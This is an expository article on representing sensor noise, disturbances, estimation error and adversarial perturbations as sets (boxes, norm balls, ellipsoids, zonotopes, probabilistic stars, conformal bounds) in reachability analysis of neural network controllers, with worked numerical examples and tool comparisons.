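# How Input Uncertainty Is Represented as a Set in Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controllers

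## The control loop, reachable sets and the operations a set must support

Reachability analysis is a method for proving that an automatically controlled system, such as a car, a drone or an aircraft, never enters a dangerous state. It computes the set of all states the system could be in at each moment, given all the starting states and disturbances the analyst allows, whereas a simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state. Interest in extending the idea to continuous systems grew in the 1990s, as Althoff, Frehse and Girard recount in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021).

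The problem becomes harder when the controller is a neural network, because a network is a long chain of nonlinear functions and acts on measurements that are never exact. A computer must also store the set of possible states in a form such as a box, an ellipsoid (a stretched and rotated ball) or a polytope (a region with flat faces). That choice strongly affects what the analysis can prove and how long it takes.

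### The loop

The plant is the physical system under control. Its state x is the list of numbers, typically positions and velocities, that determines how it will move once the inputs are given. A sensor measures the state with some error, and the network turns the measurement into a control u, such as an acceleration command. A digital controller updates u only at regular sampling instants and holds it constant in between.

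A cruise-control problem from an annual comparison of verification tools is typical. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes one car following another. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. A network of five layers with 20 neurons each receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the follower's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. The lead car starts between positions 90 and 110, and the follower starts between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. The lead car then brakes, and the task is to show that for the next five seconds the distance between the cars stays above 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed.

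In discrete time, with one step per sampling period, the loop reads:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

u(t) = network(y(t))

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

Here f advances the plant by one period, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and v is the sensor noise. The analysis needs only bounded sets W and V that contain w and v, not their probabilities. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, study the case where f is linear and assume only upper and lower limits on w and v.

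Real plants also move between samples, and a collision can happen during that time. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) handles this by appending u to the state with a derivative of zero, which holds u constant between samples. In every control period, the algorithm passes the current state set through the network to get a set of controls, pairs the two sets, and propagates the pair through the plant equations, keeping the states reached along the way as well as those at the end. immrax, one of the four tools in the 2026 comparison, does not model the hold and treats the network as if it acted continuously.

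The reachable set R(t) contains all states the closed loop can be in at time t. Starting from the set X0 of allowed initial states, a recursion defines it:

R(0) = X0

R(t+1) = { f(x, network(x + v), w) : x in R(t), v in V, w in W }

The system is safe up to step N if none of R(0), …, R(N) touches the unsafe set. It reaches its goal at step N if R(N) lies entirely inside the goal set.

### What a proof covers

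Simulation can find a failure but cannot rule one out, because any finite number of runs leaves states untried. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small system with three state variables that switches between four modes, and one of the modes appeared in only 6 of 5,000 random runs. They also report realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

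Computing R(t) exactly is also usually impossible. Althoff and colleagues explain that, for many classes of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system can reach a given state. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of R(t) and possibly other states. A method is called sound if it always returns such a set.

Soundness over many steps follows from soundness over a single step. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show this by induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. The first computed set contains X0. If the computed set at step t contains R(t), then its image under the loop contains R(t+1), the image of R(t), and the next computed set contains that larger image. So if all the computed sets avoid the unsafe set, the true reachable sets do too.

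A computed set that touches the unsafe set does not prove the system unsafe. The overlap may consist entirely of states the system can never reach, so the correct verdict is "unknown". Everett and colleagues give an example in which a small network steers a point mass along a line. The mass had to keep its position below 0.35 and end within 0.25 of the origin in both position and velocity after five steps. Their fastest method, Reach-LP, could not prove that it would. Three tighter methods proved it for the same system and network, so Reach-LP failed because its sets were too loose.

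To show that a system is unsafe, one needs a specific trajectory that violates the safety requirements. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tool CORA first runs random simulations to look for one. If it finds a violation, it repeats that run with set-based analysis before reporting it, because a numerical simulation is not sound.

A proof also covers only the model. If the real sensor noise goes outside V, or the real car brakes differently than f predicts, the computed sets guarantee nothing about the car.

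### Measuring how loose a set is

Conservativeness is the excess of the computed set over the true one. The simplest measure compares the widths of the two sets along one coordinate. Area and volume ratios combine all coordinates in a single number, but they grow quickly with dimension. A set that is 10 percent too wide in each of 12 coordinates has about three times the true volume, although a user might consider it a good fit.

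The true reachable set is rarely known, so researchers compare the computed set with samples. Everett and colleagues estimate the excess by dividing the area of the computed set by the area of the smallest box around simulated states and subtracting 1. On the point-mass problem, Reach-LP scored 848 in 0.63 seconds, and an older method based on semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimisation, scored 206 in 20.31 seconds. Reach-LP with the initial set cut into 16 pieces scored 19.87 in 9.87 seconds. These scores somewhat overstate the excess because the samples all lie inside the true set and usually do not fill it.

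A third measure is the number of specifications a method proves. Users care about it most, but it is coarse and depends heavily on the chosen problems. Even an extremely loose set passes if the unsafe states are far away.

### The operations

One pass around the loop requires the same few operations on sets, whatever shape the sets have.

| Operation | Meaning | Use in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Multiply every point of a set by a matrix | Network weights, linear plants |
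| Minkowski sum | Add every point of one set to every point of another | Disturbances, sensor noise, approximation errors |
| Image through an activation function | Apply the network's nonlinear function to every point | Every hidden layer |
| Support function | Find the largest value of a linear expression over a set | Bounds on neurons, enclosing boxes, safety checks |
| Intersection and containment checks | Test whether a set touches another or lies inside it | Unsafe sets and goal sets |

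The Minkowski sum adds every point in one set to every point in the other. This is right for noise that is independent of the state, but a state and the control computed from it vary together, so their Minkowski sum can include combinations that never occur.

A family of shapes is closed under an operation if the result is always in the family. Boxes are not closed under linear maps. Rotating a square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has twice its area. Ellipsoids are not closed under Minkowski sums or intersections (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019, *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*). When a family is not closed under an operation, the algorithm must enclose the result in a larger member of the family, and the extra states stay in the computation from then on. Closure is useful only if the result can be computed with acceptable effort. Polytopes are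 closed under Minkowski sums, but the sums take a lot of computation.

Even quite flexible families of sets are not closed under smooth activation functions. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope, a shape whose boundary can follow polynomial curves, exactly equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval. Their method, like much of the field, replaces the function with a simpler one that the family can handle, bounds the resulting error, and adds the error back as a set by a Minkowski sum.

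The support function deserves a closer look because so much else reduces to it. For a bounded, closed set S and a direction ℓ (a vector of coefficients) it is

ρ_S(ℓ) = max { ℓ·x : x in S }

*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) relies on two rules that make support functions easy to compute. For a linear map M, the support function of the mapped set in direction ℓ equals that of the original set in direction Mᵀℓ. For a Minkowski sum, it equals the sum of the two sets' support functions in the same direction. An algorithm that needs only a few directions can therefore avoid much of the work of computing the full set.

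Safety checks often require only support function values. In the cruise-control problem, the distance rule holds exactly when follower position minus lead position plus 1.4 times follower speed is at most −10, so checking it at a given moment takes one support function value. For the initial set, that value is 11 − 90 + 1.4 × 30.2 = −36.72, well below −10. If the goal is a polytope, checking containment takes one value for each face. Computing the smallest box around a set in n dimensions takes 2n values, as *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) notes.

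The computation needed to evaluate the support function depends on the set's shape. Ellipsoids and zonotopes (a centre plus bounded multiples of fixed vectors) have a closed-form formula, while a polytope requires solving a linear program. For a non-convex set, the support function describes only the convex hull, so any dents or holes are lost.

### Passing a set through the network

Each layer of a standard network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function to every coordinate of the result. Three such functions are common in controllers. ReLU, max(0, z), replaces negative values with zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar curve from −1 to 1.

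The weights are a linear map, which is easy to compute for most shapes. ReLU folds any set that contains both positive and negative values of z. Exact computation is possible, but Kochdumper and colleagues note that the result can be a union of up to 2^v convex sets for v neurons, which is about 10^15 sets for 50 neurons.

Linear relaxation avoids the explosion. It replaces the activation function with two straight lines, one above it and one below it, which are valid as long as z stays in a known range from l to u. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the cases for ReLU:

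- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and both lines are exact.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is always z, and both lines are again exact.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1.

So only neurons whose range straddles zero introduce error, and a smaller input set leaves fewer such neurons. For sigmoid and tanh, suitable tangents and chords play the same role.

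CROWN extends this from one neuron to a whole network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* to certify that small changes to an image could not alter a classifier's answer. To bound an output from above, the method starts at the last layer, where the output is a linear expression in the final hidden neurons. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the previous layer's weights to get a linear expression in the neurons one layer back, and repeats both steps until only the network's input remains. The lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

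A small network shows the benefit. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be F = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), whose true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic passes a separate range through each neuron, so it loses the fact that both terms depend on the same x. It puts the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, and so bounds F between −1 and 2. CROWN treats the first term as exactly x + 1, because its input is never negative. It bounds the second term above by the line (x + 1)/2 and below by the line x. The lower line comes from Zhang and colleagues' rule of taking α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and 0 otherwise. Because the second term is subtracted, the upper bound on F is (x + 1) − x = 1, and the lower bound is (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0. These bounds give the exact range.

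The bounds are rarely exact for larger networks. The method must first compute the range of every hidden neuron by running the same procedure on each earlier layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that the backward pass often gives significantly tighter bounds than building the relaxation forward, layer by layer, with moderately more computation.

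CROWN bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input. Maximising the upper function and minimising the lower one over the input set gives numerical bounds, and both operations amount to evaluating the set's support function. The set can be a box, a norm ball or a polytope. If the bounds are too loose to settle a property, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe splits the input box and computes bounds for the pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

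### The choice of shape

This leaves open which shape to carry from one step to the next. When Everett and colleagues enclosed their reachable sets in polytopes with more faces, the sets shrank, but computing time grew in proportion to the number of faces. The four tools in the 2026 comparison use different shapes on the same problems. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals or polytopes. JuliaReach passes zonotopes through the network and uses Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) for the plant, while CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds. A closer fit takes more computing time at every step, but a poor fit adds states the system cannot reach, which every later step must then include. The user needs a shape precise enough to prove the property in the computing time available.

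## From sensor noise and disturbances to a set

The initial state, the sensor noise v and the disturbance w in the loop equations are not known exactly, so the analyst has to specify a set of possible values for each before any tool can run. In many systems, uncertainty also comes from errors in the state estimate that the network may act on, and from an attacker who may alter the network's input.

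### Where each uncertainty enters

| Source | Place in the loop | Natural set |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown initial state | x(0), once | Box from stated tolerances, or the last estimate's error set |
| Measurement noise v | y(t) = x(t) + v(t) | Box from sensor tolerances |
| Estimation error e | u(t) = network(x(t) − e(t)) | Ellipsoid from a Kalman filter, or zonotope from a set-based observer |
| Process disturbance w | x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)) | Box, or a set fitted to recorded errors |
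| Tampering d | u(t) = network(y(t) + d(t)) | Norm ball around the true observation |

Sensor makers normally state a separate, independent tolerance for each instrument, so the natural set is a box. Everett and colleagues used boxes for both sensor noise and disturbances on a quadrotor model with three positions and three velocities. Each measurement could be off by up to 0.001, and a disturbance of up to 0.005 acted on each equation of motion. Their method took 4.89 seconds to compute bounds on the next 1.2 seconds of flight, divided into 12 steps.

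Data sheets rarely give bounds for disturbances. One option is to run the real system, record the difference between each observed state and the model's prediction, and enclose these differences in a set. Althoff (2021), in *Guaranteed State Estimation in CORA 2021*, points to conformance checking, a family of methods that choose the noise sets so that the model can reproduce every recorded run. The resulting set covers the recordings, but later disturbances may fall outside it.

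Recorded errors can also form separate clusters, for instance when tyres either grip or slip. A convex set around both clusters includes the errors between them, which may never occur. Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, avoid this by allowing nonconvex disturbance sets. Instead of assuming a known plant model, their method computes all the models that fit the recorded data and the noise bound, and propagates the state set through all of them.

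*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* takes a simpler approach, covering sensing errors, modelling errors and disturbances with a single box around the current state estimate. The box describes the start of a planned trajectory, so noise that continues after that needs its own set at every step.

Tampering differs from noise because the attacker can choose d with full knowledge of the state and the network. Researchers usually limit d to a norm ball. Worst-case analysis needs no change because it already covers every value in that set. A probability estimated from ordinary sensor errors, however, gives no guarantee against an attacker who deliberately picks the worst error.

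### Fixed and fresh noise

A misaligned sensor has a constant offset, whereas electronic noise changes from sample to sample. Everett and colleagues assume that v and w can take new values at every step. Because these values can also stay constant, the resulting reachable set always contains the one for a fixed offset with the same bound, and it can be much larger.

Take a plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) that starts at 0, with a measurement y = x + v, |v| ≤ 0.1, and a controller u = −1.5y. The closed loop is

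x(t+1) = −0.5 x(t) − 1.5 v(t)

After one step, x lies within ±0.15 in both cases. If v is constant, then x(2) = 0.75v − 1.5v = −0.75v, which lies within ±0.075. Fresh noise can change sign between steps, so its two effects can add up, and x(2) can be anywhere within ±0.225. In the long run, the state converges to −v if v is constant, at most 0.1 from the target, while fresh noise can push its distance from the target arbitrarily close to 0.3.

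To analyse a fixed offset, one adds it to the state with the equation v(t+1) = v(t). The same method works for an unknown vehicle mass or friction coefficient. The set must then preserve the relation between x and v. If a tool encloses the pair in a box after the first step, it loses this relation and gets ±0.225 again. A slow drift lies between the two cases, and one can model it by adding a state that changes by at most a small amount per step.

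Modeling a fixed offset as noise that can change at every time step is sound but conservative. The reverse is unsound, because an analysis that holds changing noise fixed omits sequences that can happen.

### What correlation does to the shape

Many controllers get their state estimate from a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements. Alongside the estimate, it computes a covariance matrix P, which describes how large the errors are and how they vary together. If the errors are Gaussian with covariance P, the natural set is the ellipsoid

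{ e : eᵀP⁻¹e ≤ c }

where c sets the probability that the error lies inside. For two errors, c = 5.99 gives 95 percent.

Suppose both errors have standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.9, as might happen when a filter infers position and velocity from the same sensor. The variance is then 1.9 along one diagonal and only 0.1 along the other. The ellipse has half-axes √(5.99 × 1.9) = 3.37 and √(5.99 × 0.1) = 0.77. Its area is π times their product, and any other shape that encloses it is larger:

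| Set | Size | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 95% ellipse | Half-axes 3.37 and 0.77 | 8.2 |
| Rectangle aligned with the ellipse's axes | 6.75 by 1.55 | 10.4 |
| Box aligned with the coordinates | 4.90 by 4.90 | 24.0 |
| Circle | Radius 3.37 | 35.8 |

The coordinate-aligned box has nearly three times the area of the ellipse. Two of its corners contain errors like (2.4, −2.4), which is almost 11 standard deviations from the center along the narrow diagonal. A smaller box can reach 95 percent without enclosing the whole ellipse. Each error stays within ±2.24 with probability 97.5 percent, and the box with those limits has an area of 20.1, still 2.4 times that of the ellipse.

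When two errors have correlation r, the enclosing box has 4/(π√(1 − r²)) times the area of the ellipse. This ratio is 1.27 for uncorrelated errors and rises to 9 at a correlation of 0.99. The rectangle rotated to align with the ellipse's axes avoids most of this excess area. It is a zonotope whose two generators, the fixed vectors that span the set, lie along those axes.

### Set-based observers

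A set-based observer assumes bounded noise and computes a set that is certain to contain the true state, whereas a Kalman filter's ellipsoid contains the error only with some probability. Althoff sorts set-based observers into three types.

Strip-based observers go back to the 1960s. They first predict the set of possible next states from the plant equations. Each sensor reading y with tolerance σ then restricts the state to a strip, the set of states whose noise-free reading would be within σ of y. The observer intersects the predicted set with all the strips. If the sets are ellipsoids or zonotopes, the intersection must be enclosed in a new ellipsoid or zonotope. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) notes that constrained zonotopes, whose coefficients must also satisfy linear equations, are closed under intersection, linear maps and Minkowski sums. But computing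 explicit bounds from a constrained zonotope requires solving a linear program, which according to Althoff is often too slow for real-time use.

Set-propagation observers correct the estimate by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and the predicted measurement, and apply this correction to a whole set without computing an intersection. They can also compute the set for the next step before the next measurement arrives, which a controller needs. Interval observers compute an upper and a lower bound for each state variable.

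Althoff tested these methods on a simulated chain of six water tanks, three of which had level sensors accurate to 0.2 metres. Every method ran within the half second between measurements. In the linearised version, the tightest bounds for the tanks with sensors were about ±0.20 metres, hardly wider than the sensor tolerance. For the other three tanks, the tightest bounds ranged from ±0.36 to ±2.74 metres.

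Set-propagation observers with zonotopes gave bounds that were on average 1.6 to 1.8 times as wide as those of the tightest observer for each tank. Those with ellipsoids gave bounds 37 to 40 times as wide, in about a tenth of the time. The test somewhat favours zonotopes, because all the noise bounds were intervals and an ellipsoid has to enclose a box at the start. But a ball around a six-dimensional cube is only 2.4 times as wide as the cube, so most of the gap probably comes from enclosing the result again at every step.

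An observer runs during operation and uses the measurements it receives. A safety proof made beforehand has to cover every possible measurement sequence, so it needs an equation for the estimation error.

### State and estimation error in one set

Consider a linear plant x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) with measurement y(t) = C x(t) + v(t). A linear observer, also called a Luenberger observer, updates its estimate z by

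z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t) + L (y(t) − C z(t))

The gain L determines how strongly a measurement corrects the estimate. With the error e = x − z, subtracting the second equation of motion from the first gives

e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t) + w(t) − L v(t)

The control u cancels, so the error's evolution does not depend on the network's output. With a suitable L, A − LC shrinks old errors, so the error stays bounded. For nonlinear plants, *Interval Estimation for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Systems by Zonotope Analysis* (2025) derives the same equation with an extra term, the difference between the nonlinear function's values at the true state and at the estimate.

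The noise must be bounded but need not follow a particular distribution. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) chooses the gain L of a perception-based observer so that the observer's error stays inside a constrained zonotope. The noise may have a non-zero mean and may be correlated over time. Under these conditions, a Kalman gain can lead to bias or even instability.

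The network acts on the estimate z = x − e, so the state follows

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B network(x(t) − e(t)) + w(t)

Both equations contain e(t) and the same disturbance w(t), so the state and the error are correlated. Storing them as one vector (x, e) in one set preserves this correlation. Each disturbance then adds the vector (w, w), and each sensor error adds (0, −Lv).

A plant with one state variable shows how much this matters. Let A = B = C = 1 and L = 0.5, let the controller output u = −z, and let w and v each lie within ±0.1. Then:

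x(t+1) = e(t) + w(t)

e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + w(t) − 0.5 v(t)

If e starts within ±0.3, it stays there, because 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.3. After the first step, x lies within ±0.4. The next input to the controller is x(t+1) − e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + 0.5 v(t), which lies within ±0.2. An analysis that stores x and e as separate intervals can only subtract one interval from the other, which gives ±0.7, so it would have to bound the network over a range 3.5 times as wide as necessary.

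The joint set has twice as many dimensions as the state, which is a drawback for large systems. *Robust Output Feedback MPC with Reduced Conservatism under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (2020) uses separate bounding sets for the control error and the estimation error. Separate sets take less memory, but on their own they do not show which control errors can occur with which estimation errors.

### When the noise has no bound

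Gaussian noise is unbounded, so errors can fall outside any bounded set the analyst picks, and the proof holds only with some probability. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) treats this case for a single pass through a network. It takes an ellipsoid that contains the input with a given confidence and computes a corresponding ellipsoid for the output.

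In a closed loop, the noise has to stay in its set for the whole run. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) connects probabilistic and worst-case analysis by proving that if the noise stays within its bounds at every step of a run with probability at least 1 − α, then worst-case reachable sets computed from those bounds contain the whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because the trajectory can leave the computed sets only if the noise has already left its bounds.

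A 95 percent set at each step falls far short of this. If the errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all 50 errors in a 50-step run lie inside their 95 percent ellipses is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. The usual remedy is the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total failure probability within 5 percent over 50 steps, each step is allowed 0.1 percent. In two dimensions this raises c from 5.99 to 13.82, so the area of the example ellipse grows from 8.2 to 18.9, about 2.3 times, and its width grows by about half. With six state variables the width grows by only a third, but the volume becomes 5.7 times as large.

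The union bound does not require independence, but it is loose when errors persist. For example, if a Gaussian offset stays constant, a single 95 percent set is enough for a run of any length.

Researchers disagree about whether a probabilistic guarantee is good enough. Zhang, Niazi and colleagues argue that it may not be enough when no violation is tolerable, and that worst-case sets avoid assuming a distribution that may be wrong. But a hard bound is also an assumption, and Waite and colleagues point out that a worst-case error bound for a camera and the network that interprets its images may be impossible to obtain without strong and often unrealistic assumptions.

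### Probabilistic star sets

A confidence set records only the probability that the noise lies inside it, not which errors within it are more likely. A probabilistic star also includes the relative likelihood of these errors. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a probabilistic star by a centre, a matrix of generators, linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α, and a normal distribution for α. The probability of the set is the probability that an α drawn from this distribution satisfies the inequalities.

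A linear layer changes the centre and the generators but leaves α unchanged. When a set straddles the kink of a ReLU, the algorithm splits it in two there and adds one inequality to each piece. Every final piece therefore corresponds to a known region of the original α. The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of the pieces that violate the property. This method works for piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU and for linear plants, and the noise must follow a truncated Gaussian distribution with fixed limits.

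In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues applied the method to ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. For one network and property, it produced 376,352 output sets, of which 80,621 were unsafe. The computed probability of a violation was 9.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the run took 21 minutes. Discarding sets with a probability below 10⁻⁵ cut the time to under four minutes, but raised the upper bound on the violation probability to 5.4 percent, because every discarded set might have been unsafe.

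The computed violation probability of 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the truncated input set contained only 98.66 percent of the full Gaussian distribution, so the violation probability under unbounded noise could be anywhere from 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.34 percent. Nearly all of that range comes from inputs the analysis did not examine. Second, ten million random samples produced only 4 violations, an estimated probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the computed probability implies about 90. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large.

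The tool also checks closed loops. On a cruise-control system, Tran and colleagues obtained a probability of 0.9512 that a required property holds, in 1.8 seconds for 10 steps and 29 seconds for 50. A rival method took 357 seconds for 50 steps and showed that the property holds with a comfortable margin. Given that margin, and because the probability is the same for every run length, the remaining 5 percent probably lies outside the truncated starting set and is not a real risk of failure.

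### Conformal prediction for learned perception

When a network estimates the state from camera images, there is no known formula for its errors. Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound without assuming a particular distribution. The user records N runs and gives each one a score, such as its largest perception error. The user then sorts the scores in increasing order and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. With 99 runs and α = 5 percent, the bound is the 95th smallest score. The score of a new run is at or below the bound with probability at least 1 − α.

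The only essential assumption is exchangeability, which means that the recorded runs and the new one are equally likely in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy it, but successive errors within one run generally do not, so each run gets a single score. The alternative is to compute a separate bound for each time step and combine them with the union bound, but this needs a lot of data. For a failure probability of 0.1 percent per step, the rule needs at least 999 runs to give a finite bound.

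A single bound for the whole run must cover the largest error at any moment, so it can be too loose for the rest of the run. Perception errors often depend on where the vehicle is or how fast it moves. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions. A run's score in each region is its largest error there. The method splits the total α among the regions, so the union bound covers a handful of regions instead of every time step. The reachability analysis then applies the bound for the region that the state set touches, and branches if the set touches several.

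The guarantee holds for runs with the same controller, distribution of starting states and sensing conditions as the recorded runs. Retraining the controller changes which states the vehicle visits, so the user has to record new runs. The probability is an average over random starting states, so runs from a particular state may fail more often. Geng and colleagues tested their method on blurred images that the perception network had not seen in training. The calibration runs had the same blur, so the test does not cover a change in conditions after calibration.

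Geng and colleagues compared their bounds with an earlier conformal method that varies the bound over time. They first tested Mountain Car, a simulated car that must gain momentum to climb a hill and here estimates its position from images. At 95 percent confidence over 90 steps, using seven regions reduced the total width of the reachable sets from 5.51 to 4.36, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48 because the state sets kept crossing region boundaries. With only two regions, the sets were much wider than with the earlier method.

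The second system was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser range measurements. The best total area was almost the same for the two methods, 2.456 square metres against 2.469. The new method proved that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, while the best bound from the earlier one was 19.99.

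## Boxes and fixed norm balls

The simplest way to store an uncertain state is as a centre c and a radius r, which together stand for every point within distance r of c. Such a set is a norm ball, and its shape depends on how one measures distance. Three norms of a vector z are common:

- the 1-norm, ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |zₙ|
- the Euclidean norm or 2-norm, ‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + … + zₙ²)
- the maximum norm, ‖z‖∞ = the largest |zᵢ|

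In two dimensions, the 1-norm, Euclidean and ∞-norm balls of radius r are a diamond, a disc and a square, with areas of 2r², πr² and 4r². The differences grow quickly with dimension. In six dimensions, the Euclidean ball fills 8 percent of the cube with the same radius, and the 1-norm ball fills only 0.14 percent.

The maximum norm suits separate sensor tolerances, because each reading can be off by up to r regardless of the errors in the others. The 1-norm limits the sum of the absolute errors to r, which few instruments guarantee. Under that limit, one reading can be off by the full r only if the rest are exact.

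### From images to states

Norm balls came into the verification of neural controllers from image classification, together with the methods for bounding networks. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Certifying that no such change exists requires a definition of "small", and a norm ball defines it with a single number, its radius. A single number works for images because all pixels share one brightness scale, usually 0 to 255.

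A vehicle's state mixes metres, radians and metres per second. A norm ball of radius 0.1 allows an error of 10 centimetres in position and 5.7 degrees in heading. With the heading in degrees, the same radius allows an error of only 0.1 degrees.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) gives every coordinate its own radius εᵢ. The ball centered at c contains all x for which the vector with entries (xᵢ − cᵢ)/εᵢ has norm at most 1. A coordinate with no uncertainty has radius zero. The set is a box under the maximum norm and an axis-aligned ellipsoid under the Euclidean norm. Rescaling the state and then using a single radius has the same effect.

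### The dual norm

Linear relaxation bounds a network by linear functions of its input, so an analysis constantly needs the largest value of some expression a·x over the input set. For a norm ball, a short formula gives it. Write x = c + r y, where y has norm at most 1. Then

a·x = a·c + r (a·y)

Only the last term depends on y. By definition, the largest value of a·y over all y of norm at most 1 is the dual norm of a, so the maximum of a·x over the ball is a·c plus r times the dual norm of a.

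The best y is easy to find in each case. In the maximum-norm ball, every yᵢ can be +1 or −1 to match the sign of aᵢ, so the dual norm is the sum of all |aᵢ|, which is the 1-norm. In the 1-norm ball, the whole budget goes to the largest coefficient, so the dual norm is the maximum norm. In the Euclidean ball, y points along a, and the dual norm is again the Euclidean norm. For a = (3, 4) and r = 0.1:

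| Ball | Worst offset from the centre | Dual norm of a | Excess over a·c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | (0.1, 0.1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| Euclidean norm | (0.06, 0.08) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| 1-norm | (0, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 |

When each coordinate has its own radius εᵢ, one multiplies each aᵢ by εᵢ before taking the dual norm. If the second coordinate in the example is ten times as accurate, with a radius of 0.01, the excess over the box falls from 0.7 to 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.34. Using a radius of 0.1 for both coordinates would make the excess about twice as large as necessary.

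This formula is the main reason norm balls require so little computation. Evaluating the support function takes one multiplication per coordinate and a sum, while a general polytope needs a linear program. Storing the set takes only two numbers per coordinate.

### Choosing actions under perturbed observations

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. In one common form, a network estimates a Q-value for each available action, the total future reward the agent can expect after taking that action. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. A small error in the observed state can change which action has the highest Q-value.

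*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced CARRL, the method of Everett, Lütjens and How, which uses bounds on the network's outputs to choose an action. A certificate for an image classifier only shows whether the answer could change, but a robot has to act either way. CARRL assumes that the true state lies in a ball of given radius around the observation. Linear relaxation and the dual norm give a lower bound on each action's Q-value over this ball, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. For example, it chooses an action with a Q-value of 0.7 at the observed state and a lower bound of 0.5 over one with a Q-value of 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.2.

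The method also bounds how much value the agent loses by not knowing the true state. This loss is at most the highest upper bound on any action's value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's value.

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole for up to 200 time steps. An adversary that could shift each state variable by 0.075 cut the ordinary controller's average from 200 steps to 105. With an uncertainty radius of 0.1, CARRL averaged 200 steps under the same attack. Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds.

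In a pedestrian-avoidance simulation where only the other agent's position was uncertain, the reward dropped sharply for radii above about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Against an adversary, the best radius was close to the adversary's actual budget. Under random uniform noise, the best radius was smaller than the noise limit, because such noise seldom reaches its worst case. For radii below 0.1, tighter bounds from a full linear program led to the same action as the looser bounds more than 99 percent of the time.

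The guarantee concerns only the network's Q-values and assumes that training has made them correct. Those values are also based on the assumption that the agent will see the true state from the next step on, but a faulty sensor usually stays faulty.

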